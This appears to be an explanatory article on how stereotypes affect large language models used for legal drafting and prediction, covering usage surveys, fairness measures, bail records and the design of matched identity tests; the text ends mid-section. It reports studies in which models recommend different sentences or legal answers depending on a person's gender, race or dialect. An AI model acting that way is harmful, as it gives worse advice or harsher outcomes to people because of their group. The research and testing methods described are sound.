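# Bias in large language models used for legal drafting and legal prediction

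## How legal work uses language models and how stereotypes get into them

Lawyers, judges and people without lawyers use large language models to write legal documents, to read them and, in some experiments, to decide cases. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces an answer piece by piece, choosing likely continuations. Researchers have found that changing only a person's gender, race or other identity in a case can change the criminal sentence a model predicts or the argument it proposes, although the size and direction of the change vary with the model and the test. One likely cause is stereotypes in the text the models learned from. A stereotype is a trait, motive or role attributed to a person because of their group, such as the assumption that a mother will be the main carer after a divorce.

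### Four uses

Drafting covers contracts, pleadings (the documents that set out each party's claims or defences) and the strategy behind them. *Navigating the AI legal landscape* (Blasi Casagran, Ballesta Martí and colleagues, 2026) examined three tools that law firms had built for their own use. One, built by a large national firm, prepares documents, proposes strategies and can set out the buyer's and seller's positions in a complex sale contract in two minutes, though a lawyer does all the final work. The 17 American public defence professionals interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) thought AI was least compatible with courtroom representation and defence strategy. Models sometimes propose defence strategies based on stereotypes.

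Judgments are long, so summarising them is an obvious use for a language model. Deroy and Maity (2023), in *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, used two OpenAI models to summarise judgments of the Indian and United Kingdom Supreme Courts. They split each judgment into 1,024-word pieces, summarised each piece and joined the summaries in order. Those models are long out of date, and current ones can process far longer documents at once. But a summary still keeps only a small part of the judgment, and a reader who relies on it does not see what it left out.

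Members of the public also ask these systems legal questions directly. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) write that anyone with an internet connection can now get interactive guidance on their own case, including which statute applies, how the procedure works and how to word a complaint (the document that opens a civil lawsuit). Universities are working on narrower tools for the same people. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*, Lynch describes one that would direct people without lawyers to legal help suited to their situation.

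Legal prediction means using a model to forecast or recommend a legal outcome, such as a sentence, verdict or custody split. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a popular LLM decided the same cases as human judges under nearly the same conditions. The LLM applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions were close to those of students who also took part. However, a model can follow every precedent and still treat groups differently, because sentencing and custody law leave a good deal to discretion.

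### How common the use is

Most lawyers who answer surveys on the subject now use AI at work. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) puts the share at 83% of more than 700 lawyers. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62% in Texas, up from 30% two years earlier. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use it at least once a week. These figures probably differ partly because the surveys reached different lawyers and framed their questions differently. In Texas, legal research is the most common use, at 53%. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers, which is relevant to choosing what to test.

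Judges use the tools less often. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, contacted a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 replies. Of those who replied, 38.4% had never used an AI tool in their judicial work, and only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was again the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers. Interest in AI may have affected which judges replied, and only six appeals judges took part, so the figures are a rough guide to federal judges as a whole.

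Court filings provide evidence that, unlike surveys, doesn't depend on what people are willing to report. The largest figures come from a Stanford study of complaints in four state courts, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026). In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints examined from 2022 looked as if AI had helped write them, but over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same proportion for San Francisco County and adds that the figures exclude debt collection cases. The steepest rise was among people representing themselves. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72% of their complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024, while the share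 for complaints filed by attorneys was about one third.

Ordinary AI-detection software performs poorly on legal text, so the researchers had to adjust it to produce these numbers. A detector looks for phrasing typical of AI, but legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard passages, which gives the detector less evidence. On one set of 2026 Santa Clara complaints, a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% as AI-written, depending on its settings. To choose between such results, the researchers needed filings whose origin was fairly certain. They took nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, a mistake typical of AI, and added a set of controls. They then calibrated the detectors to estimate how many new complaints look more like the filings with fake citations than like complaints written before ChatGPT.

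Stanford HAI calls the resulting estimates conservative, which is plausible because the method is built on filings with invented citations. People who file these have generally not checked their drafts, so the method may well miss lawyers who carefully rewrote the model's text. The estimates also don't show whether a model wrote a complaint from scratch or only polished it, since the two can look much the same.

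Work on the federal courts shows the same rise at a lower level. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector over a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints and found AI-generated text in 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) instead uses a measure of style based on how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. By that measure, the share of flagged complaints rose by a net 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. The paper treats the measure as a proxy, not as proof that any particular person used AI.

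Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors flag the writing of non-native English speakers too often, and that in one study paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, which partly answers the concern about false positives, though the overall rate could hide a higher one among non-native speakers. Paraphrasing would lower the estimates, so it gives no reason to doubt the growth. The exact percentages are much less certain than the upward trend.

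### How a model learns and what temperature does

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a passage such as "the court sentenced the defendant to" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Nothing in this procedure separates rules of law from the habits of the people who wrote about them. If the texts associate one group with remorse and another with danger, the model predicts them better by reproducing those associations.

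After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction training teaches it to do so. Developers show the model example requests with good answers, and often have people or other models compare several answers to the same request, then adjust the parameters towards the preferred ones. This makes the model more useful and usually more polite. The politeness can mislead a tester, because training that discourages insulting language may not remove the underlying association. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study of state complaints, makes a related point in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). He thinks it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English", because developers have trained and tuned them to give a certain kind of output.

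When the model answers, it computes a score for each possible next token and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly. With scores z, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that only three continuations are possible, "probation", "prison" and "a fine", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at T = 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. By convention a temperature of zero means always taking the top score.

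Changing the temperature does not change the model's scores, so it cannot remove a stereotype. A low setting can even make a slight stereotype look absolute. If a model choosing between prison and no prison gives prison a 51% probability for one defendant and 49% for another, at temperature zero it will choose prison every time for the first and never for the second. At a temperature of 1, the difference would be hard to detect without a great many runs.

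### Where the stereotypes come from

Stereotypes can reach an output from judgments and other legal writing, from the general text of the web, and from the user's own prompt.

Legal writing enters a model through general training, since many courts publish their opinions, and often again through fine-tuning, a further round of training on specialised documents. One of the legal summarisers that Deroy and Maity tested had been trained on 2,700 litigation releases and complaints from US courts, then on 7,030 Indian judgments paired with summaries. Such texts mention men more often than women. In the UK judgments, Deroy and Maity counted 94,407 male-related words and 53,826 female-related ones, a ratio of about seven to four, and the Indian judgments had a similar imbalance. These counts don't measure what the judgments associate with men and women.

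Before LLMs came into wide use, researchers measured those associations with word embeddings. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two lists ranges from −1 to 1. To look for a gender stereotype, researchers can subtract the similarity of "he" to family words from its similarity to career words, do the same for "she", and then subtract the second result from the first. With invented figures, if "he" scores 0.45 for career and 0.30 for family while "she" scores 0.35 and 0.40, the association is 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20. Zero would mean that the text favors career over family by the same amount for both words.

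Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2020), in *Stereotypes in High-Stakes Decisions*, applied this idea to US appeals judges. They used each judge's opinions to compute a "gender slant", the strength of the link between male words and career and between female words and family. The published version, *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (2024), found that judges with a higher slant were more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if the lower-court judge was a woman than if the judge was a man. They also assigned fewer opinions to women and cited fewer opinions by women. Because cases reach these judges almost at random, differences in caseload are unlikely to explain these results. Matthews and colleagues (2022) applied embeddings to court opinions to study race as well as gender.

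These older studies bear only indirectly on current models, because a classic embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas an LLM computes a new one for every context. The work on judges shows that judicial opinions contain gender associations and that these associations correlate with real decisions. To find out whether a model trained on those opinions will favour one party over another, researchers have to test the model.

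The web supplies far more training text than the courts do, and it also contains stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, found marked gender stereotypes in embeddings from several datasets, especially about professions. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) tracked such associations through a century of American text and compared them with census data. A model's answer to a legal question can therefore reflect assumptions that no judge ever wrote down. Models' outputs have also changed in response to attributes that court records do not mention, which is hard to explain by training on judgments alone.

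Users can introduce stereotypes through the prompt. If a father asks how to prove that his "hysterical" ex-wife is an unfit parent, he supplies the stereotype himself, and the model may well answer as if it were true. Other prompts contain only an identity cue, which is anything that indicates a person's group, such as a name, a stated label, a dialect or earlier conversation. The cue is harmless in itself but can trigger an association the model learned in training. When Blasi Casagran and colleagues asked about gender bias in terminology, the global law firm in their study replied that its tool's answers depend heavily on the prompt and that lawyers need training in how to write one. People who write their own legal complaints seldom get such training.

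### Unequal outcomes and harmful portrayals

A stereotype in a model's legal output can cause two kinds of harm, which fairness researchers often call allocative and representational. Allocative harm changes what a person gets, for example by lengthening a recommended sentence, reducing a parent's share of custody, or weakening a claim for damages. Representational harm changes how the document describes a person or group, as when a draft calls a mother emotional and a father firm for the same conduct.

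Unequal recommendations and demeaning descriptions can occur separately. A model may recommend a 14-month sentence for one defendant and an 11-month sentence for another on identical facts, in two equally courteous memos. The harm is visible only when someone compares them. A custody memo may describe the mother in demeaning terms and still propose an equal split. The recommendation does not disadvantage her, but the description can go into the file, where a judge or an opposing lawyer may read it later.

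Ash and colleagues found that appeals judges whose prose was more stereotyped were also harder on rulings made by women. Reading a language model's prose takes much less work than running the same case many times with different identities, but prose free of stereotypes is weaker evidence of equal treatment in a model than in a judge. Judges write in their own words, while developers train models to sound courteous whatever they recommend.

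## Deciding what counts as bias in a legal output

A matched test runs the same case several times and changes only a person's identity. Before running one, the tester has to decide which differences between the answers would count as a failure. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures in JudiFair, its benchmark of Chinese criminal cases. In plain terms, these are inconsistency, directional bias and unequal error. Because each measure detects a different fault, a model can do well on one and badly on another.

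### The three measures

Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the output changes when an irrelevant fact changes, whatever the direction:

inconsistency = (cases in which the output changes) / (all cases tested).

A test of several attributes produces one such share for each. Hu and colleagues combine them in a weighted average,

I = Σ w(k) p(k) / Σ w(k),

where p(k) is the share for attribute k and w(k) is the number of usable cases for it. If changing the defendant's gender alters the output in 10% of 1,000 cases, and changing religion alters it in 25% of 500, then I = (100 + 125) / 1,500 = 15%. The average hides the poor result for religion, so a tester should report the separate shares as well.

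Inconsistency ignores the size of a change, so one extra month counts as much as ten extra years. In a drafted document the wording nearly always changes, so the tester has to compare something narrower, such as the requested remedy. Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero. An inconsistency of 15% therefore means little without the re-run baseline, which is how often the answer changes when the tester runs the same prompt again.

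Directional bias is a systematic shift of outputs for or against one group. For sentences, the simplest version is the average difference over n cases,

D = (1/n) Σ [s(i,B) − s(i,A)],

where s(i,B) is the sentence the model predicts in case i for a defendant from group B, and s(i,A) is its prediction for the same case with a defendant from group A. A positive D means longer sentences for group B. If a model adds a year for women in half the cases and takes a year off in the other half, D is zero although the inconsistency is 100%.

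Unequal error means that predictions lie further from the real outcomes for one group than for another. With y(i) as the real sentence in case i,

E = (1/n) Σ [|s(i,B) − y(i)| − |s(i,A) − y(i)|].

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a prediction 50 months too long counts the same as one 50 months too short.

An invented example from Hu and colleagues shows why both measures are needed. A model predicts sentences of 100 months for men and 200 for women, when both received 150. With women as group B, the directional bias D is 100 months. But both predictions are off by 50 months, so E, which compares accuracy, is zero. An audit that compared only accuracy by gender would miss that the model predicts sentences twice as long for women as for men.

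If the model instead predicts 140 months for men and still 200 for women, D falls to 60 months. The errors are now 10 months for men and 50 for women, so E is 40 and the model shows both faults. Unequal error can also occur with no directional bias in months. For example, if the real sentence in each of two cases is 150 months, and the model predicts 150 for the man both times but 100 and then 200 for the woman, D is zero and E is 50.

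Unequal error is harder to measure in a matched test because each case has only one real sentence, given to one real defendant. When the tester changes a male defendant to a woman, the "error" for the woman is the difference between the model's prediction and the sentence the court gave the man. If courts sentence women more lightly and the model has learned this pattern, its predictions for these women will look inaccurate.

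### Isolating the effect of identity with a regression

Most prison sentences are fairly short and a few are very long, so the long ones can dominate an average in months. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate directional bias with a regression on the logarithm of sentence length. With only two versions of each case, it is

ln(s + 1) = γ + αG + Σ β(i)C(i) + ε.

Here s is the predicted sentence in months. G is 1 if the defendant in that version is a woman and 0 if he is a man. C(i) is 1 for every version of case i and 0 for all other cases, γ is a constant, and ε is the remaining variation. Adding 1 to s avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

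Each case i has its own term β(i), which absorbs everything that the versions of the case have in common, including the offence, the injuries, the defendant's record and the way the facts are worded. So α measures the average difference between versions of the same case. A plain comparison of men's and women's sentences could not separate this from differences in the crimes they had committed. If every case has exactly one male and one female version, α equals the average difference in log sentence within the pairs, which a tester can calculate in a spreadsheet.

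The versions of a case are not independent evidence, since they share facts that may shift several answers in the same direction. The regression accounts for this by grouping the versions when it estimates the uncertainty of α. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a no-code toolkit for the whole procedure.

When sentence length is measured on a logarithmic scale, a coefficient of α multiplies the sentence by e^α. A coefficient of 0.05 multiplies it by about 1.051, which adds roughly 18 days to a one-year sentence, three months to a 60-month sentence and nine months to a 15-year one. In one of the models that Hu and colleagues tested, the coefficient for women was 0.055, which adds a little over three months to a 60-month sentence.

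The coefficient can be read directly as a percentage only when it is small. For another model, the coefficient was −0.513 when the judge had no savings instead of a million yuan, which means sentences were about 40% shorter, not 51%.

The regression covers only answers that contain a number of months. JudiFair instructs the model to leave the duration empty for an acquittal, a life sentence or a death sentence. If the model gives a man 15 years and a woman life for the same crime, the regression cannot compare the two sentences. The worst disparities could be missing from α, so a tester should compare verdicts and types of sentence separately.

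### When identity is legally relevant

All three measures assume that the attribute should make no difference, but in some cases it legally should. For example, a public official who takes money for a favour may be guilty of bribery, so changing the official's occupation to farmer changes the legal case. Hu and colleagues removed bribery and other crimes of public office from their tests of occupation and education, but not from their tests of gender. They also excluded defendants under 18 or over 75 and victims under 18 or over 60 from their tests of age. These exclusions reflect Chinese sentencing rules, which can treat people in those age groups differently, so tests in other countries need different exclusions.

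In a hate-crime case, the victim's group can be part of what the prosecution has to prove. Suppose the attacker shouted anti-Muslim insults, and a tester changes only the victim, from a Muslim to a Christian. The evidence of motive no longer fits, so a different answer may be correct. A fairer test would change the insults as well. Similarly, in a discrimination claim, the tester has to change the claimant's group and the employer's alleged motive together.

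*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains test questions whose right answer depends on group membership. In one, a clothing store bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads. Under US law, the store may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must reasonably accommodate a hijab. In another, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The answers to asylum questions also depend on group membership, since one religious group may face persecution in a country where another does not.

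Each of the eight benchmarks by Wang and colleagues has 1,000 questions where the groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they don't. The main score is the share of questions calling for different answers in which the model picks the correct group. Guessing scores a third, and a model that always treats the groups alike scores zero. A second score penalises models that also distinguish between groups where they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A good result on such a benchmark may only show that the model ignores identity, even where the law requires attention to it.

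Before seeing any outputs, the tester should write down which attributes are irrelevant to which legal questions. For example, a job applicant's hijab is relevant to whether a store must relax its dress rule, but not to how much compensation she should get for a broken wrist.

### Past judgments or equal treatment

Even for attributes that are clearly irrelevant, people disagree about what to compare the model with. One side uses past judgments, because a model that forecasts what courts will do is useful only if its forecasts are close to what they have done, and because judgments are the best record of how judges apply vague rules to particular facts. Equal treatment alone also proves very little about quality, since a model that recommended 20 years for every shoplifter would score perfectly on measures of inconsistency and directional bias.

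The other side wants equal treatment whatever the past shows. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, illustrates the danger of using the past as the standard with the grades that an algorithm gave English school leavers in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped exams. The algorithm succeeded in reproducing past results by adjusting grades to match each school's record. But it capped the marks of strong pupils at schools with weak records, which disproportionately hurt Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils.

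Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model can satisfy it by reproducing past outcomes with equal error rates for each group. "Bias transforming" measures require equal rates of decisions, such as the same share of each group getting bail. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), they classed 13 of 20 existing measures as preserving and the other seven as transforming. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that recorded outcomes can justify a disparity between groups under a test of equal error rates, but not under a test of equal decision rates.

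Equal decision rates are a stronger demand than equal answers in a matched test, which compares a man and a woman in the same case. Equalizing rates across all the men and all the women, whose cases may differ, could require different decisions in similar cases. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) accepts this, and argues that historically disadvantaged groups should get an advantage to make up for past inequality. Wachter and colleagues likewise think that EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to forbid unequal treatment, but this does not settle what a court elsewhere may do.

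Past judgments may also be untrustworthy for reasons unrelated to a defendant's group. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that written judgments lean towards guilt, and that developers usually train prediction models on facts as the prosecution stated them. A matched test built from such judgments gives both defendants the same slanted facts. It can still reveal whether the model treats them differently, but it may not show whether the model is too harsh on both.

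Judges can also take account of things the law tells them to ignore. In the war-crimes appeal used for *Judge AI*, 31 US federal judges were more likely to rule for a defendant who regretted the violence than for one who mocked the tribunal, although this had no legal relevance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ignored it. Measured against the judges, GPT-4o got this wrong, and measured against the law, the judges did. The paper leaves open which of them judged better. (The remorseful defendant was also a Croat and the other a Serb, so nationality may have contributed to the judges' preference.)

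Knowing what the tool is for settles much of the dispute. A defence lawyer warning a client about the likely sentence needs an accurate forecast, including any disparity that local courts produce. A judge asking for a recommendation should not receive one that repeats that disparity. For a tool that recommends, equal treatment in matched cases is the better test of bias, and distance from past judgments is a separate check on competence.

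### What bail records leave out

Bail, the release of an accused person before trial, poses a harder problem than sentencing. A sentencing record contains the sentence, but a bail record often lacks the outcome that the model has to predict. The judge wants to know whether a defendant would come back to court if released, and nobody observes this for a defendant who stays in jail.

In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants whom judges had denied bail had a recorded failure to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as escape or death. The jail brought these defendants to court, which is why their records make them look like the most reliable in the state. People who couldn't pay their bail, or paid only part of it, usually stayed in jail too, and 99.3%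 of them appeared.

A developer or tester has to decide how to handle these cases. Steging and Zbiegień compared five options, each of which rests on an assumption that no one can check.

| What to do with detained defendants | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded appearance | They would have come back if released |
| Count them as failing to appear | None of them would have come back |
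| Leave them out | Judges detained people more or less at random |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who were unlikely to get release | The data include everything that influenced the judges, and everyone had some chance of release |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar released defendants | The chosen measure of similarity captures what matters |

Three standard types of machine-learning model, none of them an LLM, were trained with each option. The choice of option changed the predictions more than the type of model did, although leaving out the detained defendants gave nearly the same results with or without the extra weighting. Because the outcomes are missing from the data itself, anyone checking an LLM against these records would have the same problem.

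Steging and Zbiegień did not compare errors between groups, but a hypothetical example shows how they could differ. Suppose judges detain 20 of 100 defendants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A tenth of the released defendants in each group fail to appear, eight in A and six in B. If all the detained defendants would have appeared, the true failure rates for the full groups are 8% and 6%. If none would have, they are 28% and 46%. A model that predicts 10% for everyone overestimates the risk under the first assumption and greatly underestimates it under the second, and in both cases its error is larger for group B.

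Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two extreme assumptions as lower and upper bounds. If a conclusion about bias holds under both, it is fairly safe. If it reverses, the record isn't enough to settle the matter. Treating detention as proof that someone would have fled is also dangerous because a model trained that way can recommend more detentions, which then become evidence for the next model. Defendants can do little to contest an outcome that a statistician filled in, since they cannot show what they would have done.

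A matched test of bail recommendations avoids these problems because it compares the model's answers for the same defendant with different identities, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. Researchers can therefore measure inconsistency and directional bias even when they can't measure unequal error.

### Stereotyped text and discriminatory decisions

The three measures apply to decisions, so stereotypes in the text need a separate score. Under JudiFair's instructions, for example, the model may not explain its answer and returns only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and the number of months. Hu and colleagues could find directional bias in those answers even though they contained no prose where a stereotype could appear.

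A stereotype can appear without affecting the decision, as in a custody memo that demeans the mother but still proposes an equal split. The law may have left no room for a different result, or the stereotype may have concerned something irrelevant to the result. The tester should record the stereotype but has no evidence that the decision was discriminatory.

Many general bias tests blur this distinction. In a common one, a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and researchers compare the occupations. Wang and colleagues point out that the test does not specify whether the answers should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. It can show that an association exists, but not that the model would act on it in a case about unequal pay.

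In *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2026) gave nine LLMs 70 yes-or-no decisions with no single correct answer, looked for stereotypes in the choices, and assessed which of these might lead to prejudice or discrimination. They found that some of the models' judgments could have discriminatory results. This method is a good way to decide which stereotypes to investigate first, but a legal tester still has to check whether those stereotypes change the outcome of a case.

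The text score also needs a rule for stereotypes that a document reports without endorsing. A complaint about a manager who called women too emotional to lead has to quote him. Someone who only counted offensive phrases would rate that complaint as more biased than a draft that left out the evidence.

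## Building test cases that differ only in a person's identity

A tester who measures inconsistency or directional bias attributes every difference between two answers to identity. This is justified only if the two versions of the case differ in nothing else. Writing such versions takes some work, because details throughout a case file indicate people's identities, and most of those details also indicate other things about them.

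### From one case file to matched versions

The tester should choose a case in which the person's group has no bearing on the legal question and the law leaves room for more than one answer. If every court would throw the claim out, the model will probably reject it no matter who brings it, and the test will miss any bias the model has.

The next step is to find every passage that reveals identity. A name can appear in the case title, the witness statements, the signature and the email addresses. Pronouns and words such as "wife" or "son" indicate gender. A school, a church, a neighbourhood or the way someone speaks in a quoted interview can suggest race, religion or nationality.

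In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built such test cases from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each containing a résumé and the transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name throughout, changing the pronouns to match and altering other signs of race or gender. The models they tested are now old, but the method suits legal files just as well.

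Some replacements change the facts of a case. If a custody file mentions breastfeeding, the tester has to cut that passage from both versions before changing the mother to a father, or pick another case. A new surname can hide that the defendant and the victim are brothers. The tester may also overlook clues to the original identity. If the file still says that the defendant sang in the choir of a historically Black college, that clue is the same in every version, so it doesn't favour either one, but it may contradict the new name and weaken its effect.

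Software that compares two documents word by word can list every remaining difference, and the tester should be able to explain each one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared 14,440 pairs of prompts this way after translating them into another dialect. The translation kept every number and barely changed the length. The only other regular difference was that it sometimes replaced a place name with a nickname, such as Chi-Town for Chicago. For a longer file, a lawyer who doesn't know the purpose of the test should also read both versions and say whether any relevant fact has changed.

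Another useful check is to ask the model, in a separate session, to infer the person's race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

Each version should go to the model in a new session. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models showed more bias when they rated matched tweets together than when they rated them separately. A tool that reads one file at a time never makes such a comparison, but some files contain statements from two people, such as a custody file with a statement from each parent. For those files, the realistic test is to show the model both statements, then swap the dialects between the parents and run it again.

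### One question, four cues

A tester might want to know whether a user's race affects a model's answer to this prompt: "I'm a shift supervisor at a warehouse in Ohio. I work 50 hours a week and get no overtime pay. Is my employer breaking the law? Answer yes or no." US law exempts some supervisors from overtime, so the answer isn't obvious. The tester can signal the user's race in at least four ways.

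To signal race through a name, the tester adds a note saying that the user is called Tyrone in one version and Greg in the other. Some chat products store notes like this about their users. Names also suggest class, age and religion. Tonneau and colleagues used one list of distinctively White men's names that includes Yitzchok and Boruch, which are Jewish names, and one list of Black men's names that includes Abdul and Mohammad. Using several names per group makes the results depend less on the oddities of any single name, but it doesn't remove the effect of a trait that many names on the list share.

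**Stated label.** The note describes the user as a Black man or a White man. Only one word changes, so the test cases differ in little besides race. However, few people describe themselves this way when they ask about overtime, and training may have made a model especially careful with such labels.

**Dialect.** The tester rewrites the question in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar: "I be working 50 hours a week and they don't give me no overtime. My employer breaking the law?" The "be" marks a habit, which keeps the meaning of the original. "I been working 50 hours a week" can suggest that the long hours began some time ago, and the length of the underpayment affects how much the employer owes. A native speaker should therefore check every sentence. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate the 546 pieces of text that made up their prompts,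 and a native speaker then checked them and corrected two, both for verb forms. Dialect also signals class, education, region and formality.

A tester can signal a user's race by placing a real conversation between a model and a Black or White user before the question. In one example from Tonneau and colleagues, a Black man had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, which also suggests that he owns a large luxury car. Adding a conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and raised its reading level by about five school grades.

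Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess whether the user was Black or White, with "unknown" as a third option. The last column below shows how often GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | What the tester changes | What else it can carry | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | One word in a note about the user | Class, age, religion | 9–36%, depending on the list of names |
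| Stated label | One word in a note about the user | Little, though it may look like a fairness test | 99% |
| Dialect | The grammar and spelling of the question | Class, education, region, formality | 10% |
| Earlier conversation | The text before the question | Topic, length, tone, signs of wealth | 0.2% |

The low figures for names are consistent with what Gaebler and colleagues found, because a first name on one line is a much weaker signal than a name and pronouns repeated throughout a file.

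A cue can also change the answer when the model doesn't identify the group. OLMo2 7B, a small open model, never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet its answers differed more by dialect than the other models' answers did. It may have been responding to the wording alone. This distinction matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, though not to a user who gets worse advice.

### How far the cue decides the result

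Tonneau and colleagues tested how much the choice of cue matters by running 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, OLMo2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law. For the legal task, they combined 197 situations with 63 US cities to make 5,000 questions, each asking whether someone's treatment of the user was illegal. The models could answer only yes or no, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

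For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the average answer from the answer given with no cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of shifts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.98 between the Black and White versions of the same cue, and about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. A Black name therefore affected the answers in much the same way as a White name, and rather differently from a question in African American English.

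This is not very surprising, because a long conversation before a question changes the prompt in similar ways regardless of who had the conversation. The correlation of 0.98 also doesn't rule out bias. If a model answered yes 5 percentage points less often to Black users on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

Tonneau and colleagues divided the rate of "yes" answers for Black users by the rate for White users. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, this ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue. A "yes" meant that the law was on the user's side, so some cues made the model look biased against Black users and others in their favour. The gaps were small: if White users got a "yes" to 33% of their questions, Black users would get one to between 31.6% and 33.8%. The type of cue had a larger effect than the group. In a smaller sample of the legal questions, GPT-5.2 said yes to between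 27% and 38%, depending on the cue.

Results on the same legal task differed between the two small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, so no cue gave Black users an advantage. For OLMo2 7B, it ranged from 0.984 to 1.063.

Three models were tested on three kinds of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for race. A tester using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a test with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases, but that goes too far because the majority isn't necessarily right. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which could easily outweigh dialect.

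Reading level explains part of the variation between cues. The race the model inferred also explains part of it, and usually had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, however, the inferred race made no clear difference, so the cause of the gaps there is still unknown. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money, so the exact ratios may not apply to the many current models that reason before they answer.

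### Real conversations before legal questions

Tonneau and colleagues took their questions from an earlier study, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), in which real conversation was the only cue to the user's identity. Kearney and colleagues used 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with various language models. They placed each conversation before each of 100 legal questions and gave the combined text to two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They then measured how likely each model was to give the answer that helped the user, for example that an employee may refuse to let an employer track their phone.

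Qwen3 gave helpful answers slightly more often to Black users than to White users, and slightly less often to users of mixed ethnicity than to White users. Llama 3 showed no ethnic bias on the legal questions, but it gave helpful answers more often to women and non-binary people than to men. Across all the groups in the study, including those based on age, religion and region, the two models' legal biases tended to run in opposite directions (correlation −0.52), so testing one model is a poor way to predict bias in another's legal advice. On medical and political questions, the two models' biases mostly ran in the same direction.

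Kearney and colleagues measured these effects in log-odds, which for a probability p are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

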